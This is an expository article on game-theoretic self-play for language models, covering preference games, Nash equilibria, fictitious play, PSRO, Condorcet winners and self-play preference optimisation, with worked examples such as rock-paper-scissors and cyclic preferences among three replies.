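# Equilibrium-seeking self-play in language model preference training and red-teaming

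## Background: preference training, zero-sum games and two ways to find an equilibrium

Equilibrium-seeking self-play trains a language model as a player in a game, with the aim that no opponent has an edge over it. Researchers use it for preference training and red-teaming. In preference training, the model plays against copies or earlier versions of itself and is scored by how often people, or a model standing in for them, prefer its reply to the opponent's. In red-teaming, an attacker model writes prompts meant to make a defender model misbehave, and both learn from the result. The algorithms are older than language models. Fictitious play dates from 1951, and policy-space response oracles (PSRO) grew out of work on planning and on game-playing programs. For both, theorems describe where play ends up under certain conditions.

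### From human choices to a trained model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt, and writes a reply by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and reward, such a rule for acting is called a policy. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe the usual way to fit a policy to human preferences. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then train it to imitate good example replies. The resulting model usually serves as the reference policy for the training that follows.

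Then they collect choices. A person sees a prompt $x$ with two replies and picks the better one, and the record keeps the prompt, the winner and the loser. From many such records the developers fit a reward model, which gives a single reply $y$ a score $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)}+e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

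Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The formula follows if a person perceives each reply's score plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like, and picks the higher one. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores count, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Since each reply gets one number, the scores always rank the replies in a single order, so they can't represent preferences that run in a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

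In the last stage reinforcement learning pushes the policy $\pi$ towards high scores, less a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ puts weight on replies that the reference policy would rarely give. The scores are least trustworthy on those replies, because few people have compared anything like them. The optimal policy $\pi^*(y|x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the reference policy gives two replies equally often and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring reply gets 73% of their combined probability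 at $\beta=1$ and more than 99.99% at $\beta=0.1$. A reply that has zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its score.

Summing over all replies is infeasible, so training estimates these quantities from samples. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the closed form to express score differences in terms of the policy's probabilities, puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, and fits the policy to the recorded pairs.

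In this pipeline the policy optimizes a fixed target, because the scores don't change once they are fitted. In a game, a player's score depends on what another player does, and that player is learning too.

### Equilibrium and exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. In rock-paper-scissors, a win has a payoff of 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Players may choose at random, so a strategy is a set of probabilities over the moves. A best response is a strategy that does best against a given opponent. Paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has one. All equilibria of such a game have the same payoff, called the value of the game.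 At equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time, and the value is 0.

Exploitability measures the distance from that point by what it costs. It is the amount by which the best possible opponent beats the value of the game. Always playing rock has exploitability 1, since paper wins every round. Playing rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each has exploitability 0.25, because paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. The duality gap adds up both players' exploitability. For strategies $p$ and $q$ and a table $A$ of payoffs to the first player, it is

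$$\mathrm{Gap}(p,q)=\max_i (Aq)_i-\min_j (A^\top p)_j,$$

the most that the first player could win against $q$ less the least that the second could hold $p$ to. It is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Usage differs in the literature, and the same strategies can appear twice as exploitable in one paper as in another. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, average over the two players, while McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, add them up and call the sum exploitability. When the payoff is a win rate, as in preference training, the value is one half, and exploitability is the best opponent's win rate minus one half.

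An equilibrium strategy protects against every opponent, but it may not take full advantage of a weak one. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move with equal probability only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, while paper would win every round.

### Answering the last move, or the average

Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors open with rock, then always play the move that beats their opponent's last one. Both switch to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, and the cycle repeats forever. Each move beats the one before it, so a player who tested each new strategy only against its predecessor would seem to improve steadily, even though every strategy in the cycle is as exploitable as the first.

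The average over this cycle is a third for each move, which matches the equilibrium only by coincidence. If rock beats scissors by 2 points instead of 1, the players go round the same cycle with the same average, but the equilibrium moves to a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. Someone who plays each move a third of the time then loses an average of a third of a point per round to an opponent who always plays rock.

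Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, is a small change to this procedure. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes it as best-responding to the opponent's average strategy in place of the last one. Each player counts the opponent's past moves, treats the frequencies as a mixed strategy, plays a best response to it, and updates the counts. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with ties going to rock before paper before scissors, the players choose rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives exact formulas for the run, from which these figures follow:

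| Rounds played | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Exploitability of the average | Next moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 0.222 | rock, 7 times running |
| 900 | 280, 300, 320 | 0.022 | rock, 61 times running |
| 90,000 | 29,800, 30,000, 30,200 | 0.002 | rock, 601 times running |

The average frequency of each move approaches one third, but the current move never settles, and the runs of the same move get longer. The difference between the average iterate and the last iterate matters a good deal for language models. The last iterate is the final policy of a training run, and the average iterate is the mixture of all the policies the run passed through. After 90,000 rounds of this game, the average iterate is very nearly an equilibrium, while the last iterate plays scissors and the next 601 all play rock.

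Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play works in every finite two-player zero-sum game, however the players break ties. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) states her theorem in terms of exploitability, which goes to zero for both players' average strategies. The averages approach the set of equilibria, but when a game has several, they need not converge to one of them. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) gives games in which the average keeps moving without converging under any tie-breaking rule. This is harmless for someone who only wants a strategy that is hard to beat, since every equilibrium in the set is equally safe.

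Fictitious play may never reach an equilibrium if the game is not zero-sum. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes an example that Lloyd Shapley found in 1964, a variant of rock-paper-scissors with three moves per player and payoffs that do not sum to zero.

Robinson's theorem also gives no rate of convergence. In rock-paper-scissors the duality gap shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$ after $t$ rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that this rate holds generally. Wang refuted the conjecture for play without ties after the first round, using a game of ten moves in which the gap shrinks like $t^{-1/3}$. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that no single power of $t$ holds for all games. For every whole number $k \geq 2$, there is a game with $(k+1)^2-5$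 moves per player in which the gap shrinks like $t^{-1/k}$. At $k=8$, the game has 76 moves per player, and halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds.

The general upper bound, $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ for players with $m$ and $n$ moves, is too weak to be useful for language models. Zeng and colleagues give the vocabulary of Llama 3 as 128,000 tokens, which makes about $10^{51}$ possible ten-token replies to a single prompt. With that many moves, the exponent is so close to zero that the bound barely shrinks as $t$ grows. Any practical speed of convergence has to come from structure in the game that the theorem does not use.

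Exact best responses also cannot be computed in practice when the strategies are neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) discusses a generalised, weakened form of fictitious play that allows approximate best responses and slightly perturbed averages. It has similar guarantees, provided the responses keep improving as play goes on. Practitioners also often weight recent opponents more heavily than old ones, which *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) treats as one setting of a general rule for averaging over the past. This weighting differs from Brown's procedure, and Robinson's theorem does not cover it.

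### Growing a population

PSRO keeps a short list of complete strategies instead of counting single moves. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a generalisation of the earlier double oracle algorithm.

1. Start each player with a population of one or a few policies.
2. Let every policy play every opposing policy many times, and enter the average results in a payoff table.
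3. Treat the table as a small game in its own right and compute a mixture over the population, typically its Nash equilibrium.
4. Hold the opponent's mixture fixed and train a new policy against it by reinforcement learning, as a best response.
5. Add the new policy to the population, fill in the missing entries of the table, and go back to step 3. Stop when no new policy gains anything.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the population starts with only rock, the best response is paper, so the algorithm adds it. With only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the algorithm adds scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No strategy beats that, so the loop stops. Lanctot and colleagues note that the algorithm has to list every strategy in this game.

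They also show that the older methods differ in how step 3 weights the policies. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives an endless cycle in which each new policy responds only to the previous one. Fictitious play puts equal weight on every past policy, and double oracle uses the equilibrium of the small game.

That last version is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in any finite game, and Zhang and Sandholm (2024) give a one-sentence proof in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*. Every pass adds at least one new unmixed strategy to some player's list, unless both best responses are already there, in which case nobody can gain by deviating and the mixture is an equilibrium of the full game. Since a finite game has finitely many unmixed strategies, the process must eventually reach that point. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy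 Space Response Oracles*, show that the training in step 4 need not find the best response, so long as it always has some chance of finding a profitable deviation when one exists. The guarantee applies to the final mixture over the population, not to the newest policy, which is only a response to the previous mixture and may be very easy to beat.

The number of passes is finite but can be very large. In one of Zhang and Sandholm's games, each player names a number, and the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 if it is larger by exactly one. At equilibrium, both players name the largest number available. But the best response to a population is never more than one above its current maximum, so the maximum rises by at most one per pass, and the number of passes is exponential in the size of the game's description. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, for any rule that computes the mixture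 from the population's own payoff table, there is a game in which the loop either fails to reach an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In practice, Zhang and Sandholm report, tens or hundreds of passes have been enough for strong play in very large games.

Stopping early is also risky, because the mixture can get worse before it gets better. McAleer and colleagues give an example with three strategies, in which the second beats the first by 1 and the third beats the second by 2. A population containing only the first strategy has a duality gap of 2. After one pass, the equilibrium of the small game is to always play the second strategy, and the gap has risen to 4. Their anytime double oracle method fixes this by choosing each player's mixture against an opponent who may use any strategy in the full game. In the same example the gap falls to 4/3, and in general it never rises.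 The drawback is that step 3 now needs best responses from the full game as well.

With neural networks, the weak point is step 4. If training always comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best response and the newest policy gains at most $g$, the mixture's exploitability is at most $g+\varepsilon$. But $\varepsilon$ is unknown for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so the measured gain is only a lower bound on the true exploitability. Bighashdel and colleagues cite the term "resource-bounded" equilibrium for the result, meaning that no one could refute it with the computing power available.

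Both methods' guarantees apply to two-player zero-sum games with good enough best responses, and they cover an average or a mixture of policies. A language-model developer, however, wants to ship one model. To play a mixture, the developer would have to keep every policy in it and draw one at random for each prompt. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) cites the memory and sampling this requires as a reason to look for algorithms whose last iterate converges.

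Researchers applied the theory to language models hoping to find an equilibrium policy, which by definition is preferred at least half the time against any rival. Munos and colleagues set this as the target for preference training. Researchers have since applied PSRO to attackers and defenders in red-teaming, hoping to train a defender that holds up against attackers it never faced in training.

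## The game between two policies under human preferences, and its equilibrium

To turn preference training into a game, Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model. It takes a prompt $x$ and two replies, $y$ and $y'$, and gives the probability $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. Developers can start with a language model prompted to pick the better of two replies, then train it on recorded human choices. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, its output approaches the true share of people who prefer $y$.

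One player picks a policy $\pi$ and the other picks $\pi'$. Both policies write a reply to the same prompt, and the first player's payoff is the probability that a person prefers the reply from $\pi$, averaged over prompts and replies:

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x),\;y'\sim\pi'(\cdot|x)}\big[\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

The second player's payoff is $1-\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$. The two payoffs add up to 1, so subtracting one half from each gives a zero-sum game with the same equilibria.

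### Why the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time

An equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ has the best worst case: it maximises, over all policies $\pi$, the lowest win rate that any opponent can hold $\pi$ to. Copying shows what that win rate must be. A policy that plays against an exact copy of itself wins half the time, because $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y')$ and $\mathcal{P}(y' \succ y)$ add up to 1 and both orders are equally likely. Since the opponent can always copy, no policy has a worst case above one half. But if the opponent has to commit first, the first player can copy too, and so can always get at least one half. Von Neumann's theorem states that the order of commitment makes no difference to the value of the game, so the value is exactly one half, and

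$$\mathcal{P}(\pi^* \succ \pi') \geq \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'.$$

The theorem needs players who can mix their moves, since in rock-paper-scissors any unmixed move loses to another.

One language model is enough for self-play because the game is symmetric. A policy that guarantees the first player a payoff of one half guarantees the second player the same.

This symmetry must also hold in the preference model, but it often doesn't. A model that reads two replies in sequence can give a different result when their order is swapped. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that several preference models in use, including that of Munos and colleagues, have outputs for the two orders that need not add up to 1. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) avoids the problem by querying each pair in one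 order only and setting the entry for the other order to one minus the result.

The guarantee is modest. A win rate of one half is a tie, and it is an average over people, so a particular group may dislike most of what the equilibrium policy writes. The guarantee also holds for preferences as the preference model estimates them, and Hosseini and colleagues bound the effect of errors in that model. Their method draws replies from the reference policy, uses the preference model to compare every pair, and adopts the equilibrium of the resulting table as its policy. With enough draws, that policy's duality gap under people's true preferences is at most $3\varepsilon C$, where $\varepsilon$ is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs of replies from the reference policy and $C$ equals one divided by the probability of the reference policy's rarest reply.

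For ten equally likely replies and an error of one percentage point, the bound on the gap is 0.3. This corresponds to an exploitability of 0.15, so some rival might win up to 65% of comparisons. At five points of error the bound is 1.5, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1. Hosseini and colleagues also construct cases in which every method leaves a gap of the same order. A real language model's rarest replies are so improbable that the bound is uninformative and doesn't rule out a rival that specialises in odd replies that the preference model overrates.

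### Three replies in a circle

Munos and colleagues illustrate the equilibrium with three groups of people and three replies. Group 1 prefers reply 2 to reply 1, group 2 prefers reply 1 to reply 3, and group 3 prefers reply 3 to reply 2. Each group is evenly split on the other two pairs. The group sizes depend on a parameter $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, group 1 has 23.3% of the population and groups 2 and 3 have 38.3% each.

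Reply 2 then beats reply 1 with probability 0.617, since it wins all of group 1 and half of everyone else. The same calculation gives 0.692 for reply 1 over reply 3 and 0.692 for reply 3 over reply 2. The preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. At equilibrium each reply must win exactly half the time against the mixture, since a policy would put more weight on any reply that did better. In a cycle of three, this makes each reply's share proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins over one half are 0.117 for reply 2 over reply 1 and 0.192 for each of the other pairs. Dividing each margin by the sum of all three, 0.5, gives the last column of the table.

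| | Win rate against reply 1 | Against reply 2 | Against reply 3 | Average | Equilibrium share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 0.500 | 0.383 | 0.692 | 0.525 | 0.383 |
| Reply 2 | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.308 | 0.475 | 0.383 |
| Reply 3 | 0.308 | 0.692 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.233 |

A reward model can't represent the circle. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores instead reproduce each reply's average win rate against the replies in the training data. If the three replies appear equally often, the scores are about 0.1 for reply 1, −0.1 for reply 2 and 0 for reply 3. These scores imply that reply 1 beats reply 2 in 55% of comparisons, but it actually wins 38%. With a negligible KL penalty, reinforcement learning on these scores produces a policy that always gives reply 1, and a policy that always gives reply 2 beats it 61.7% of the time.

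The reward-trained policy still has the lowest exploitability of any policy that always gives the same reply, at 0.117 compared with 0.192 for always giving reply 2 or always giving reply 3. It also wins exactly half of its comparisons with the equilibrium mixture. The mixture is the better choice only against an opponent who knows that the model always gives reply 1 and therefore plays reply 2.

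A more practical difference is that the reward model's top-scoring reply depends on how often each reply appears in the data. If the replies appear in their equilibrium shares, all three scores are equal. If replies 1 and 2 each make up 45% of the data and reply 3 only 10%, reply 2 gets the highest score, even though people's preferences are the same. With enough data, a preference model doesn't depend on these shares, because each entry in the table describes only one pair of replies. Training changes the replies that a model writes, so a developer who collects new data after each round has to refit a reward model, but can keep adding to a preference model. Munos and colleagues concede that with limited data, the preference model is also better on the kinds of replies it has seen most.

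### Disagreement does not make the equilibrium diverse

Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture suits a divided population better than a single reply does, since each group gets its favourite about a third of the time. The shares don't follow the sizes of the groups, because the equilibrium sets them so that no reply has an edge over the mixture. Reply 2 is the favourite of group 1, the smallest group, with 23.3% of people, but has a share of 38.3%. Reply 3 is the favourite of a group with 38.3% of people, but has a share of 23.3%. If group 1 shrinks further, reply 2's share rises. Similarly, in the previous section, a bigger payoff for rock over scissors made paper the most common move.

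With only two replies, the equilibrium is no longer a mixture. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B. A policy that gives B with probability $q$ wins only $0.5-0.1q$ of its comparisons with a policy that always gives A, so a policy that copies the population, giving A 60% of the time and B 40%, wins 46%. The only policy that no other can beat always gives the majority's reply, even if the split is 51 to 49. Munos and colleagues also favour the equilibrium because its shares change smoothly with the population, while the reward-trained policy jumps from reply 1 to reply 2 as $\epsilon$ crosses zero. With two replies, however, the equilibrium jumps just as abruptly when the majority switches from one reply to the other.

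The payoffs contain only pairwise win rates, so they are the same for a population in which 60% of people firmly prefer A to B and one in which every person picks A six times out of ten. The equilibrium policy is therefore also the same, even though representing the minority matters in the first population and hardly at all in the second.

Shi and colleagues ask whether a different payoff could fix this. Their goal is preference matching, in which the model gives each reply as often as people's preferences warrant. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the matching policy gives reply $y$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which is a 60/40 split in the example. They look for a rule that turns preferences into a payoff table whose only equilibrium is the matching policy. The rule must be the same for any number of replies and give every reply the same fixed payoff against itself. Every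 other payoff must depend smoothly on the ratio of the two replies' target probabilities, which is all that a pairwise win rate determines under Bradley-Terry. They prove that no such rule works for every target policy.

The last condition is necessary because a payoff that includes the number of possible replies does achieve a match. For a language model, that number is enormous and unknown. The theorem also applies only to games without a KL penalty. With a penalty, reward training can match preferences in principle. If $\beta=1$ and the reference policy gives all replies equal probability, the formula from the previous section makes the optimal policy proportional to $e^{r(y)}$.

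### Condorcet winners, Smith sets and maximal lotteries

In voting theory, a Condorcet winner is a candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival in a one-to-one contest. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, barring exact ties, the preference game has an unmixed equilibrium, where each policy always gives a single reply, if and only if some reply is a Condorcet winner. In that case it is the only equilibrium. A reply that beats every other reply also beats every mixture of them. If there is no such reply, every reply loses to some other, so an opponent could beat any policy that always gave the same one.

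If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy always gives it, even when other replies beat each other in a circle. Liu and colleagues give an example with four replies in which the first three form such a circle and the fourth is preferred to them 53%, 52% and 51% of the time, so the policy always gives the fourth. If there is no Condorcet winner, the policy mixes at least three replies, because if it mixed only two, the one that beats the other would take all the weight.

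When no reply beats all the others, the natural substitute for a Condorcet winner is the Smith set, the smallest group of replies whose members all beat every reply outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the Smith set. In the three-group example, the set contains all three replies. Liu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium policy never gives a reply from outside the Smith set, a property known as Smith consistency, but the policy may leave out some members. In another of their four-reply examples, the equilibrium policy gives three of the replies with probability one third each and never gives the fourth, although the fourth belongs to the Smith set and beats one of the others two times out of three.

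Voting theorists already knew the equilibrium mixture as a maximal lottery, which is a random draw among candidates with probabilities such that no other candidate or draw has a majority over it on average. For each prompt, this is the same as the guarantee that the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time. Hosseini and colleagues credit Maura-Rivero and colleagues (2025) with making the connection to language models. An election would hold the draw once, while a language model draws again for every user, so the probabilities become the frequencies of different answers.

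Smith consistency doesn't require the payoff to be the win rate. Shi and colleagues consider a payoff $\Psi(\mathcal{P}(y \succ y'))$ for some function $\Psi$ that is continuous at one half, and find that the game is Smith consistent exactly when

$$\Psi(t)+\Psi(1-t)=2\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for all } t, \qquad \Psi(t)<\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for } t<\tfrac12.$$

The first condition keeps the game symmetric, and the second makes losing a majority worse than a tie. Weaker conditions are enough to pick the Condorcet winner when there is one. A reply must get at least the tie payoff when it has the majority and less when it doesn't. The log-odds payoff, $\Psi(t)=\log\frac{t}{1-t}$, meets the conditions for Smith consistency. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the log-odds equal $r(y)-r(y')$, and the game reduces to ordinary reward maximisation. Otherwise, the equilibrium of the log-odds game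 still uses only replies in the Smith set.

Because only the direction of each majority matters here, a preference model can get the size of every majority wrong and still lead to the Condorcet winner, as long as it correctly predicts that this reply beats each of the others. Shi and colleagues interpret this as robustness. It is less reassuring when a prompt has thousands of near-identical good replies, because preferences between them will be close to 50/50 and a small error can reverse the majority.

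### When reward training ends up somewhere else

The game and the reward model lead to the same reply if the Bradley-Terry formula describes people's preferences exactly, the policy can put any probability on any reply, and the KL penalty is negligible. Liu and colleagues show that the highest-scoring reply is then the Condorcet winner, so both methods always give it. The three-group example violates the first assumption because its preferences are cyclic, but preferences without a cycle can violate it too.

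Liu and colleagues describe five people who rank three replies. Two rank reply 1 first, reply 2 second and reply 3 last. The other three put reply 3 first, then reply 1, then reply 2. Reply 3 is the Condorcet winner, with 60% against each rival, so the equilibrium policy always gives reply 3. Reply 1 wins 40% against reply 3 and 100% against reply 2, so its average win rate is 70%, and the reward model gives it the highest score. Reply 3 isn't obviously the better answer, since two of the five people rank it last and nobody ranks reply 1 last. Such conflicts between Condorcet's rule and the Borda count, which goes by average rank, have been debated since the eighteenth century.

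Munos and colleagues also construct a case in which the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly but the policy is restricted. The scores are 0 for reply 1, $\log 9 \approx 2.20$ for reply 2 and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for reply 3. Without the restriction, both methods choose reply 2. Now suppose the policy must give reply 1 exactly twice as often as reply 2. It can mix the two, for an average score of 0.73, or always give reply 3, for 0.69, so reward maximisation favours the mixture. But reply 3 beats reply 1 two times out of three and reply 2 two times out of eleven, so it beats the mixture 50 times out of 99. The equilibrium policy is therefore to always give reply 3.

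The two goals differ because only win rates have a ceiling. Reply 2's large lead counts in full towards the average score, but a reply that already wins 90% of its comparisons can gain only 10 more percentage points. A restriction like this can come from a KL penalty. Munos and colleagues describe a model that first decides whether to give reply 3 and, if not, chooses between the others under a heavy penalty for departing from a two-to-one reference split. Any real network is also restricted, because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. The disagreement in this example is worth only half a percentage point, and the example doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

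### How often preferences run in circles

The argument for using the game instead of a reward model depends partly on cycles in majority preferences being common. Liu and colleagues prove that only such cycles can stop a reward model from ranking every pair of replies as the majority does. This standard is lenient, because the scores have to match the order the majority prefers but not the size of the majority. Liu and colleagues also show that any cycle includes three replies that form a cycle themselves, so checking triples is enough to detect cycles.

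Group preferences can form a circle even when each person's preferences are consistent. If a third of the population ranks three replies 1, 2, 3, another third 2, 3, 1 and the rest 3, 1, 2, then two thirds prefer reply 1 to reply 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. When Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings at random, about 6% of the draws produced a circle. If three people each rank three replies at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a circle, or 5.6%.

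Liu and colleagues prove that, for a panel of at least three people, the probability that the panel's majority votes contain a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of replies grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner goes to zero, and for three people it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of replies. They prove this for people who rank at random and for the more general Luce model, in which each reply has a weight and a person builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing from the remaining replies in proportion to their weights.

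This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the theorem concerns the majority votes of small panels, while the preference game uses the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one reply to another. In the Luce model, that probability is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$ for reply $i$ over reply $j$, where the $\lambda$s are the weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with scores $\log\lambda$, so the population as a whole has no circles and a reward model fits it perfectly. The circles come from polling a few people about a great many replies, and for a fixed set of replies with different weights they become rare as the panel grows. The theorem is still a warning to developers who train on the majority votes of small panels. It also assumes that the weights stay within fixed limits, which excludes prompts with one right answer and countless hopeless ones.

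This literature contains few direct measurements of circular preferences. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard, which found a circle among the voters of a large electorate. Munos and colleagues note that whether individuals have circular preferences has long been an open research question, and cite Amos Tversky's work from 1969. Neither paper reports how often circles occur in the human choices that developers collect to train language models. The usual data, with one pair of replies per prompt, can't show this, because detecting a circle takes all three comparisons among three replies to the same prompt.

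Munos and colleagues used a large language model to compare summaries from fourteen trained models, and three of the models beat each other in a cycle. A reward-trained model beat a self-play model with a score of 51.1%, the self-play model beat a model averaged over its training run with 51.2%, and the averaged model beat the reward-trained one with 51.0%. Margins this small could easily be noise. Another model beat all thirteen others, so the equilibrium among the fourteen is to always use that model.

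Even a well-established cycle among models would not prove that people's preferences are cyclic. Munos and colleagues give an example with nine replies, numbered 1 to 9, where everyone prefers the higher number. One policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times out of nine. The policies form a cycle even though everyone ranks the replies the same way, and the equilibrium policy is to always give reply 9.

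## Self-play updates that need only one language model

Fictitious play's solution to the preference game is the mixture of all its past policies, so the developer would have to store every policy and sample from them. One checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so a hundred checkpoints take about 1.6 terabytes. The stored models must generate replies both during training and after release, and each round needs a complete reinforcement-learning run to compute a full best response.

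Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a mixture is mathematically a single policy that gives each reply its average probability across the checkpoints. But they assume that the available policies include all such averages, and a network of fixed size may not be able to represent them. The developer would also have to train another model to imitate the mixture, which would introduce its own errors.

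### Why one copy is enough

A common way to find an equilibrium is to run two learners against each other, each using a no-regret algorithm. With such an algorithm, a learner's average payoff falls short of the payoff of the best fixed strategy in hindsight by an amount that shrinks to zero. The learners' average strategies then approach an equilibrium.

Swamy and colleagues prove that the preference game needs only one learner. Suppose both learners start from the same policy. The game is symmetric, so they face the same win rates, make the same update and have the same policy in the next round. By induction their policies never differ, so the developer can drop one learner. The guarantee still covers only the average iterate.

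They call the method SPO, for self-play preference optimisation. For a language model, its update is

$$\log \pi_{t+1}(y|x) = \log \pi_t(y|x) + \eta\,\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \log Z_t(x)$$

where $\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$ is the probability that people prefer $y$ to a reply drawn from the current policy. A reply's log-probability rises by the step size $\eta$ times its win rate, and $\log Z_t$ is whatever constant makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Game theorists call this rule multiplicative weights, or Hedge.

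Applying the update $t$ times adds up all the win rates, which gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_1(y)\, e^{\eta t\, \mathcal{P}(y \succ \bar\pi_t)}$$

with $\bar\pi_t$ the equal mixture of the first $t$ policies. This has the same form as the optimal policy in reward training, with the win rate against the mixture as the score and $1/(\eta t)$ as the strength of the KL penalty. The current policy is therefore a softened best response to the average of the past, as in fictitious play, but without any stored checkpoints. As $t$ grows, the penalty fades and the response hardens. The archive is only necessary if the developer wants to deploy the average.

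### Why the updates go round in circles

In the three-reply example of the previous section, the equilibrium shares are 0.383, 0.383 and 0.233. Suppose the current policy gives the replies shares of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and the step size is 1.

| | Share before | Win rate against the policy | Share × $e^{\text{win rate}}$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 0.600 | 0.515 | 1.004 | 0.609 |
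| Reply 2 | 0.200 | 0.532 | 0.340 | 0.206 |
| Reply 3 | 0.200 | 0.423 | 0.305 | 0.185 |

Reply 1's share rises even though it is already far above 0.383. Reply 1 ties with itself, so its own share doesn't affect whether it rises. The share rises as long as reply 2, which beats reply 1, is less than 1.64 times as common as reply 3, which reply 1 beats.

Reply 2 is also growing, because it beats reply 1, which is common. Once reply 2 passes the threshold, reply 1 starts to fall. Reply 3 recovers only after reply 2 has overtaken reply 1, and its growth then pushes reply 2 down and lets reply 1 rise again. Close to the equilibrium, a full cycle takes about 68 updates at this step size.

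The last iterate circles outwards from the equilibrium, while the average iterate approaches it. When the equilibrium gives every reply some probability, it wins exactly half the time against any policy, so each update changes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy by $\log Z_t - \eta/2$. This change is never negative, because the policy also wins half the time against itself and the exponential function is convex. In the step above, the divergence grows from 0.1136 to 0.1144.

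Swamy and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a simulated four-legged robot. They set up preferences in which a final position loses to positions slightly further round the circle and, at the same angle, to positions further from the centre. During training, the robot's final position moved in full circles, so it matched the equilibrium only on average. Their theoretical algorithm returns the mixture of all policies, but the practical version returns the single checkpoint that does best on validation data, and some other policy beats that checkpoint when preferences are cyclic.

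The practical version also scores each new attempt against a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones instead of drawing fresh opponents. The queue doesn't carry over to language models because old replies answer other prompts, so a developer has to draw several replies to each prompt and compare them with each other. Swamy and colleagues ran no language-model experiments.

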